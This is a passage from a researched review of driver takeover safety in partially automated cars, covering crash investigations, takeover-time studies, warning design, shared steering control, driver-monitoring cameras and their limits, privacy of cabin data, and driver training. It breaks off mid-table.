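Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, reconstruct a crash from October 2022. A Level 2 car left a motorway by itself and entered a curved exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its automated steering stopped 2.4 seconds before the collision, and the rest of the system switched off about 0.65 seconds later. The car gave no warning. The driver started to brake and steer only three quarters of a second before the collision, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. In a second crash, two months later, a car on an urban expressway ran into a vehicle at a construction site, again without warning the driver.

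The group then tested two Level 2 models from different manufacturers on a closed track. At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. One car recognised a pedestrian standing in its path and sounded a warning, but did not brake. When the cars took bends too fast, their lane-departure warnings came less than 0.8 seconds before they left the lane. The cars also switched off their lane-keeping functions as they gave the warning, so the driver had to respond without the system's help.

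Neither car displayed a takeover request in any of the tests, so a driver who waits for a prompt may never get one. The tests covered only two models, with three runs per scenario, which is too few to show how common such failures are.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about what the automation is currently doing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as if they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. They also expect problems when people switch between vehicles. Someone who owns a highly automated car and rents a simpler one may know the difference but still, out of habit, leave a task to automation that the rented car does not have.

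Partial modes make this harder. A car may keep its speed but not its lane, or keep its lane but leave lane changes to the driver. For about 0.65 seconds before the guardrail crash, the automation had stopped steering but had not fully switched off. A driver who felt the car holding its speed had little reason to suspect that it had stopped steering.

Mode confusion also undermines the tracing condition. The driver may have understood the car's limits and accepted responsibility for it when setting off, but that understanding is of little use if they are wrong about which mode is active.

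### How long drivers take

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) is the source of the widely used range of roughly 2 to 26 seconds for drivers to resume control. In the study, 26 drivers in a simulator were asked either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that the drivers were aged 20 to 52 and travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a simulated motorway. The car issued takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with a newspaper responded more slowly and less consistently.

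No hazard was approaching in these handovers, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. The 26 seconds show how long someone may take to respond to a routine request, such as one before a planned motorway exit. Calvert and colleagues use the figure as evidence about emergencies, but it is weak evidence for that. On the other hand, these drivers received a request every minute or so, and may have been more ready than someone who has not touched the wheel for an hour.

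The broadest summary is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The paper also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of cause and effect.

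| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 s shorter |

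The figures for closed eyes and for warning signals come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take over control more slowly when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers who have time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, as a careful driver should. A short takeover time may simply mean that the situation was dangerous, so designers should not treat it as a goal in itself.

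Based on the result for handheld tasks, Zhang and colleagues recommend not allowing drivers to do them where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

Several features of the experiments probably make drivers seem to respond faster than they would on the road. Most studies tested the same people more than once, and practice alone makes them about a second faster. The averages leave out participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash can't hurt anyone, though this could just as well make people slower.

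### What the seconds mean in metres

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second. Multiplying that speed by the takeover time gives the distance the car covers before the driver responds.

| Time | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Fastest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 56 m |
| 2.72 s | Overall mean in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 76 m |
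| 7 s | Warning time in many experiments | 194 m |
| 26 s | Slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 722 m |

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment in Delft, used the 7-second warning at this speed, with a crash blocking the road ahead. Suppose the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, and the driver wants to stop before reaching the crash.

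Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², takes another 48 metres, so the driver must start braking within 5.3 seconds of the request. Gentler braking, at 3 m/s², takes 129 metres and leaves only 2.4 seconds, which is less than the overall mean. An average driver therefore has to brake harder than is comfortable. A driver who needs 6 seconds cannot stop in time and has to steer around the obstacle, which is possible only if the next lane is free.

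Designing for the average takeover time is a problem because some drivers respond much more slowly, and crashes come from those slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows drivers on average probably slows the slowest ones even more. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to accommodate the full range of times, and warn against using a figure like 7 seconds, which comes from critical situations, for routine handovers. Drivers who feel rushed may swerve or brake sharply when nothing is wrong, endangering the people around them.

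Designers cannot always accommodate the full range. A car that can detect an obstacle 200 metres away can give about 7 seconds' warning at 100 km/h. A warning 722 metres ahead is realistic only when the system has information about the limit in advance, for example from a map that shows where the motorway ends or a message about roadworks. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. When a hazard appears suddenly, the car has to slow down or steer away while the driver prepares to take over.

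### From touching the controls to driving well

Researchers disagree on when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that some count it as over when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button to resume manual driving. Others wait for the first deliberate input, commonly a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because the time people take to get their hands on the wheel varies little between scenarios, and the movement may be largely reflex.

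A driver's first deliberate input marks only the start of manual driving. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) cites studies in which drivers responded quickly but then controlled their speed or lane position worse. Judged by takeover time alone, those drivers would appear to have taken over successfully.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on ordinary roads. They looked closely at 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they had begun before the system disengaged, so most of these drivers were not responding to the disengagement.

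In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

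This makes disengagement a poor point at which to stop measuring or to switch off collision-avoidance support. At 100 km/h, a car travels another 33 metres in 1.2 seconds. The result does not prove that the handover made matters worse, since a gap that is already closing keeps closing until somebody brakes hard enough.

### How much warning to give

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and propose that a car should work out its warning time for each handover:

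Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The time budget is the period between the takeover request and the limit. The buffer is the time left after the driver has taken over, and it has to cover the braking or steering as well as any error in the prediction. It is a version of the safety buffer in Calvert and colleagues' framework, but it is measured in seconds and engineers can test it.

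Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U in which handovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then get worse when it becomes too long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is a qualitative sketch, so designers cannot use it to find the best time budget.

Published recommendations allow drivers much more time than they typically take to resume control. Liang and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the review, list studies that recommend 5 to 15 seconds. In those with enough data, the typical takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. However, in most of these studies the recommended budget was the longest that the experimenters had tried, or the only one, so the 6-second average depends partly on what researchers chose to test. Bloomfield and colleagues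 say 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover, but they cite a single 2015 study that tested only 10 seconds.

Li and colleagues arrive at much lower minimums after their track tests: 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering. Neither figure is a safe basis for design. Both include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when test drivers intervened after a car failed to recognise an obstacle. Those drivers were told to wait until a collision was no more than two seconds away. For braking, Li and colleagues add the 2.72-second mean from the meta-analysis, which many drivers exceed. For steering, they add 0.47 seconds, which is how late one of the cars issued its lane-departure warning, not how fast people react.

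A single warning time for all cars would also be wrong because the suitable time depends on speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. To adapt the warning to the driver as well, a car has to predict how long that driver will need. Researchers have trained neural networks to do this from signals such as the position of the driver's eyes, hands and feet, although it is often unclear why a network makes a given prediction. If the network wrongly judges a tired driver to be alert, the buffer has to cover the extra time the driver needs.

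### Guidelines for displays and warnings

Time helps only if the driver notices the request and understands it. The Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Groningen wrote interface guidelines for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021, *Human Factors Guidelines report 4*). They took most of the rules from five earlier documents and discussed how to formulate them at a workshop with experts. Two of the documents are guidance from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, on driver-vehicle interfaces (2016) and on Level 2 and 3 automation (2018). The others are a 2020 checklist for experts who assess vehicle displays, Dutch guidelines for in-car information, and a 1996 NASA memorandum on aviation.

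To prevent mode confusion, the car should continuously display the state of the system. Drivers should be able to check which mode is on with one simple action, such as a glance, rather than having to remember or deduce it. Related symbols should be grouped so that a driver can see at once whether the car is handling speed, steering or both. Designers should use standard symbols and no more than five colours, apart from black and white. In an automated mode, the display should also always make clear who is responsible for the driving.

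Warnings should start mildly when there is time and become more insistent as the danger grows. If a hazard is urgent from the start, the warning should be urgent too. Urgent messages should reach more than one sense and always include a sound. They should be very short, such as "take over" or "stop", and leave the explanation until the danger has passed. A sound can come from the direction of the hazard, and a visual warning should appear close to where the driver is already looking.

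The system should never disengage without alerting the driver. The car in the guardrail crash broke this rule when it stopped steering without an alert. Before a planned handover, the system should check that the driver is ready and wait for confirmation. While the driver is responsible for driving, using the pedals or steering wheel must override the system.

The evidence behind these rules is uneven. The meta-analysis supports using sound or vibration, because drivers responded more slowly to visual signals alone. It gives less support to warnings that point towards the hazard. These had almost no effect on average takeover time, though Zhang and colleagues think they may still help people respond better. The one-glance rule comes from the experts' checklist, and the advice on staged warnings comes from NHTSA's 2016 guidance. Souman and colleagues cite no source for the rule that the driver's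 input must override the system, but derive it from the driver's responsibility. It is therefore a judgement about who should be in charge, which experiments on reaction times could not confirm.

Souman and colleagues accept that some rules are open to interpretation, partly because not enough is known. The most important gap is that the guidelines require an automated car to give the driver "sufficient time" to understand the situation but do not specify how long that is, although some regulations do.

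Designers are still looking for better signals. The 2026 study of takeover reminders combines sound with scent, but drivers have to learn what an unfamiliar smell means before it can prepare them to take over. Zhang and colleagues doubt that new kinds of takeover request will save much time, and favor preparing and training drivers instead.

### When nobody takes over

If the driver does not confirm, Souman and colleagues want the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a safer speed or parking in the emergency lane. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated version for drivers who were allowed to sleep. The car raised the reclined seat, showed a red steering wheel with a written request, and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5.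 Then an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

Stopping is safe in a simulator with no traffic behind, but on a motorway it creates a new hazard. A following driver who is travelling at 100 km/h and takes 2 seconds to react needs about 104 metres to stop, even with hard braking. In fog or just after a bend, that driver may not see the stopped car in time. The occupants may also get out and walk into traffic.

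Other automated cars may not cope any better. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of the two cars failed to recognise a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h. At 100 km/h, neither car stopped for a stationary vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. A minimal risk manoeuvre in a live lane can create roughly the same scene.

Reaching the hard shoulder avoids much of this danger, but the car has to change lanes to get there, which requires working sensors and steering and a gap in the traffic. The car may have started the manoeuvre because one of these was missing. Slowing down gradually with the hazard lights on gives following traffic more warning and the driver more time to respond, but it also keeps a faulty car moving for longer.

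Pulling over can cause harm too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, then moved towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Moving out of the traffic lane is sensible after many minor collisions, but the car did not detect that she was trapped underneath. In terms of the tracking condition, it followed a general rule and failed to respond to the reason for staying still.

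A designer has to decide beforehand which failures allow the car to reach the shoulder and which force it to stop where it is. Takeover experiments are little help in making this choice because they mostly measure people who do respond.

### Steering together

A handover is difficult because the driver has to go from doing none of the driving to doing all of it. Haptic shared control avoids this by having the driver and the automation turn the wheel together throughout, and each can feel or measure what the other is doing. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a simple version of each for a driving simulator.

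A single expression covers the basic idea of both:

Torque on the wheel = driver's torque + *a* × automation's torque

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N m), and *a* is the automation's authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Under haptic shared control, *a* stays above zero. If the automation pulls left with 1.5 N m and the driver pulls right with 2 N m, the wheel turns right with the remaining 0.5 N m. The driver overrides the automation but can feel through the wheel that it is steering left. When both steer the same way, the driver feels only light guidance. Souman and colleagues recommend this continuous exchange to keep drivers involved, and give lane-centring systems as an example.

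Under traded control, *a* changes according to what the driver does. In George and colleagues' version:

- When the driver's torque exceeds 0.2 N m, *a* falls to zero and the driver alone steers.
- When the driver's torque has stayed below 0.2 N m for more than one second, *a* starts to rise again.
- It rises gradually until the automation has full authority, unless the driver intervenes first.

On a steering wheel of ordinary size, 0.2 N m is a push of about 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. A threshold this low makes it easy to take over in an emergency, but a hand resting on the wheel might also switch the automation off without the driver noticing, which is another case of mode confusion. A high threshold makes accidental takeovers rarer, but a driver who needs to swerve has to push harder on the wheel to take over.

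Returning authority to the automation also carries a risk. In the simulator, the automation followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist it had not detected, and it gave no warning. A driver who steered away and then relaxed could lose sole control of the steering after one second, or 14 metres at the experiment's speed of 50 km/h. The automation, which still had not detected the motorcyclist, would then start steering back towards its original path. A longer delay would help, but if the driver had let go by mistake, it would also leave the car with nobody steering for longer.

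Haptic shared control has no such switch, so there is less doubt about who is steering. But it meets the requirement that the driver's input override the system only if the automation's torque is weak enough for any driver to overcome. During a silent failure, the driver has to push against a system that is steering the wrong way. In the experiment that compared how much control people felt they had in each mode, drivers disliked a wheel that resisted them.

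George and colleagues chose basic versions to bring out the contrast, and left out the takeover requests and warning sounds that a traded-control system could have. Drivers also could not brake or accelerate. The torque threshold and one-second delay are therefore examples of how such a system works, not recommended values for a car on sale.

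## Monitoring the driver's attention

In a Level 2 car, the driver has to notice problems without being prompted. Carmakers therefore fit driver monitoring systems, which estimate whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they are not.

### Why people supervise reliable automation badly

A driver supervising a car that steers itself has very little to do. On an empty motorway, many minutes can pass without anything to correct, and the driver's mind wanders. Drivers come to trust the car after uneventful trips, and because failures are rare, they get almost no practice in spotting them.

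The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reviews research on everyday driving in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026). In one study, people using Level 2 systems that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5.1 km) on average, or about every three minutes at 100 km/h. These warnings don't measure attention, but they show that drivers often took their hands off the wheel despite the instructions.

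The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, measured distraction more directly. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group of drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month was distracted more than 30% of the time while the system was on. IIHS linked the technology to more distraction in all three groups it studied.

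Some owners also overestimate what their cars can do. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

Drivers' trust does not always depend on the car doing what they want. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a Level 2 system despite its name. Users described the car's braking as safe in 26 remarks, including 7 about braking that had not matched what they wanted. Such remarks do not always show overtrust, as one driver felt safe because he kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. But another did not want to be bothered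 with lane changes and assumed that the car would do them properly.

A car's limits can be hard to learn from experience. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow the car for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. According to the NTSB, Ford designed it this way because false detections could cause sudden braking in fast traffic, and the owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. A driver who has watched the car slow for moving traffic hundreds of times has little reason to expect that it won't slow for a stopped vehicle.

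### From steering torque to cameras

The simplest monitoring systems use a torque sensor in the steering column. If the sensor registers no turning force for a while, the car warns the driver to hold the wheel. In its hands-on mode, the Mach-E gives the first warning after 15 seconds.

Torque on the steering wheel is an indirect measure of attention. An attentive driver with a light grip on a straight road may apply too little force to register, and a driver who is looking elsewhere may still hold the wheel firmly. In the 2016 crash in which a Tesla hit a white truck, Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the system had detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

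Torque sensing can also conflict with the way a driver takes over. Drivers have to apply enough force to the steering wheel to show that they are present, but in some cars a little more force switches the automated steering off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency's closing analysis of Autopilot, identified 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have cancelled the steering inadvertently while cruise control stayed on. Torque sensing may make this mode confusion, described earlier, more likely.

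Camera systems look at the driver instead. A typical one works in four steps:

1. An infrared camera near the steering wheel films the driver's face, so that it can work at night.
2. Software estimates which way the head is turned, how far the eyes are open and the angle of the gaze.
3. It assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the central screen.
4. A timer measures how long the gaze stays outside the zones that count as attentive.

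The simulator study *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) used a camera that took 60 images a second to record the head's rotation about three axes, the eye opening in millimetres, and the horizontal and vertical gaze angles. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes zones, such as the windscreen or the central screen, as the most common way to represent a driver's gaze. At a distance of 70 cm, a 5-degree error moves the estimated point of gaze by about 6 cm, which rarely matters when choosing between those two zones. But a zone does not identify what the driver is looking at within it.

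### From a warning to a stop

A monitoring system has to make a driver respond as well as detect that the driver has looked away. The NTSB describes the sequence in the Mach-E, whose BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving on selected motorways:

1. After the driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the first warning is visual only and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
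2. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop when it cannot see the lane markings.

At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres before the first warning. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but produce more warnings.

Some systems also lock the driver out, so the automation cannot be switched on again for a set period. Tesla's recall software of December 2023 included a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. A lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention in future. The lockout must not cut off the steering while the driver is still looking away, so the car has to keep control until the driver resumes driving or the car stops. Stopping in a live lane has the same hazards as any other minimal risk manoeuvre.

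### False alarms and missed inattention

Every monitoring system sometimes gives a false alarm, warning an attentive driver who is, for example, checking for traffic before changing lanes. It also sometimes misses an inattentive driver and gives no warning. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

False alarms can outnumber correct warnings even when the system is fairly accurate. Suppose a driver is inattentive during 50 of 1,000 short intervals. A system that detects 90% of these gives 45 correct warnings. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 attentive intervals, it gives about 48 false ones. More than half its warnings are then wrong, and the driver may start to ignore them. Carmakers have a commercial reason to keep false alarms down, since customers notice false alarms but not missed inattention.

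A crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows how a miss can arise. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h and killed its driver. The car ahead had changed lanes just in time. The NTSB recovered a record of where the Ford's driver was looking in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
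| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver was probably following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for one second in total. Each glance reset the timer, which required only 0.2 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, sets stricter criteria for its top ratings.

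| | Mach-E in the crash | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted when they add up to 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated looks |
| Phone use | Not detected | Detected |

The driver had also received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. By the second warning, he had therefore looked away for at least 10 seconds within half a minute. Under the Euro NCAP criteria, this would count as distraction unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds in between.

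It is less certain that a stricter system would have saved the Honda's driver. The second warning came when the Ford was about 270 metres away, and its driver still went back to the screen. Another chime might have produced only another brief glance. Under the stricter criteria, the system would have detected this pattern of brief glances, but preventing the crash would also have required a response strong enough to stop it.

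### Eyes on the road

Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars at 117 km/h in a work zone with a limit of 72 km/h, killing both of their drivers. The Mach-E's monitoring system had recorded its driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It also tested another Mach-E and confirmed that the monitoring can be defeated.

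A driver can also look at a hazard without dealing with it. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard coming but expected the automation to respond. Other drivers may look straight ahead while thinking about work, which researchers call cognitive distraction. Tracking which zone a driver is looking at cannot detect this, because the driver's eyes are on the road. Tracking patterns of gaze over time may help, but carmakers would still need to distinguish a preoccupied driver from one calmly watching an empty road.

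Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it does not help while BlueCruise is steering, when a tired driver has the least to do. In the image the camera saved two seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open, but one image cannot show whether he was drowsy or blinking.

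A camera can show that a driver is probably in a position to see the road, but not that the driver understands what is happening there or intends to act. It therefore cannot establish that the driver meets the tracing condition.

### Video games and television in moving cars

A carmaker can also remove a source of distraction instead of detecting when the driver is distracted. At the end of 2020, Tesla changed its software so that people could play games on the central screen while the car was moving, not only when it was parked. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing, and some did. In late 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars. Calvert and colleagues report that within about a week Tesla issued an update that locked the games while the car was moving.

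Mercedes-Benz had a similar problem in the same year. A fault let some of its cars show television and internet pages while moving. The company reported the fault to NHTSA itself, recalled the cars and corrected the software.

Both changes were quick and did not depend on the driver's willpower. Calvert and colleagues knew of no accident caused by the games, so they had no crash data with which to measure the benefit. They also point out that the changes did not solve the underlying problem, which was that supervising the car is dull. They mention speech controls, displays that adapt to the situation and better warnings as possible further steps.

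Locking the car's own screen does not stop a driver from using a phone. In an earlier fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB found that the driver had been playing a game on his phone. Carmakers also cannot remove everything that draws the driver's eye. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation display, which he needed for the journey. Designers can simplify that display or restrict what a driver can do with it while driving, but they cannot block it entirely, as they could a game.

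### What investigators found

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a camera pointed at its operator. Federal investigators concluded in 2019 that the operator had been distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. The camera only recorded operators for later review, so it could not interrupt their inattention at the time, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

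The most extensive official evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 377 because the facts were unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

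For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria at the time. The figures cover only crashes, so they do not show how often drivers using Autopilot looked up in time, but they are strong evidence that drivers could pass the car's attention check without paying attention.

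NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier, because it monitored drivers weakly while letting them use the system widely. The agency criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

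In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot to add controls and warnings. The recall establishes that the earlier safeguards were insufficient. It does not establish that the new ones work, and NHTSA later opened a query into whether they were adequate, listing 20 crashes.

*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. In 2026 the agency upgraded another inquiry, which covers 3.2 million Teslas and concerns crashes where the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Monitoring the driver cannot fully make up for that failure, because an attentive driver may see no better in fog than the car does.

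The problem extends beyond large carmakers. NHTSA is also investigating comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In September 2026 a member of Congress asked the agency to act on misuse of Tesla's systems (Claims Journal, 2026, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*).

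Early accounts of such crashes should be read with caution. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that, according to the NTSB, he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which companies' filings listed the system as engaged, but the public versions of the records are redacted. Listing the system as engaged does not establish what caused the crash or whether the driver was watching.

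### Whether stricter monitoring helps

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone, and warns drivers sooner. These recommendations follow from how the two Ford crashes happened. Showing that such systems reduce crashes would require comparing similar cars with stricter and weaker monitoring on similar roads, and neither the NTSB nor IIHS offers that comparison.

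Safety ratings assess a system's design, so a good rating does not guarantee that the system will detect a distracted driver. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders too late or too weakly. Consumer Reports also rates these systems, and it sometimes disagrees with IIHS about the same car. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, according to the NTSB, but its monitoring still missed the driver's distraction in San Antonio.

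Studies of behaviour are also hard to interpret. The software changed during the Volvo study, but IIHS could not say whether the changes explained the differences between the study's groups. In a second study, IIHS counted the reminders, stronger warnings and emergency slowdowns that 14 people new to partial automation triggered during a month with a Tesla. A falling count could mean that drivers had become more attentive or had learned how long they could look away. Telling which requires a separate record of where the drivers were looking.

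A more basic problem with crash data is that manufacturers do not hear about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports only for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A company with better reporting can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

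IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissans with the feature had fewer crashes on motorways, but they also had fewer on slow roads, where drivers would hardly use it, so something else may explain the difference. If the feature is convenient but has no proven safety benefit, there is less to outweigh the risk that drivers stop watching the road.

Designers may also be able to keep drivers involved without relying on warnings. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to sharing the steering with the system were more willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than people used to systems that switch off when the driver steers. This supports the case for haptic shared control, though the study measured drivers' willingness to act, not crashes.

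### The objection to cabin cameras

A camera that watches a driver's face can record far more than safety requires, including who is in the car, how they look and what they do. The driver may worry that an employer, an insurer or the police will obtain the recordings. Choosing a car without such a camera is also becoming difficult, because the European Union began requiring one in July 2026, as Popa (2026) reports in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*.

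One way to protect the driver's privacy is to process the images inside the vehicle. The software can issue a warning using a gaze direction and a timer, without sending or keeping any pictures. Another is to store data only after a serious event. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's monitoring unit saves data only while BlueCruise is on, and only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking. It then keeps gaze data from 5 seconds before the event to 1 second after it, and a single image of the driver.

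These limits do not cover a separate Ford programme that collects data every second on selected motorways and sends them to the company. The data include the car's location and any warnings about the driver's eyes or hands. Drivers must consent to data sharing when they first activate BlueCruise, but can withdraw consent later and keep using the system. Ford removes identifying details for its general analysis, but investigators can still link some data to an individual car.

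Strict limits on storage also make crashes harder to investigate. In both Ford crashes, the monitoring unit's five seconds of data did not include the earlier warnings. The NTSB learned of those warnings from other data that the cars had sent wirelessly to Ford. A car could keep a longer record of gaze zones and warnings without saving more pictures. This would give investigators much of what they need and reveal less about the people inside than more pictures would. Even that record could be used against a driver, so rules on who may obtain it matter as much as how long the car keeps it.

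## Training drivers and remote operators

A warning that makes a driver look up does little good if the driver believes the car will brake for a stopped lorry. Training can correct such beliefs, but few drivers receive any. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, report that most people learn to use partial automation mainly by trial and error. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of early owners had consulted the manual.

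### What a supervising driver needs to know

Someone who supervises automation needs to know what the system cannot do, which mode is on, what they are responsible for and how long they take to resume driving. Ordinary driving tests cover little of this.

| What the driver needs to know | Example | Closest part of an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| The system's limits | Above 105 km/h, one car's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle it has never detected moving | Rules and stopping distances that apply to any car |
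| The current mode | The automated steering has switched off but the cruise control is still on | Using the car's basic controls |
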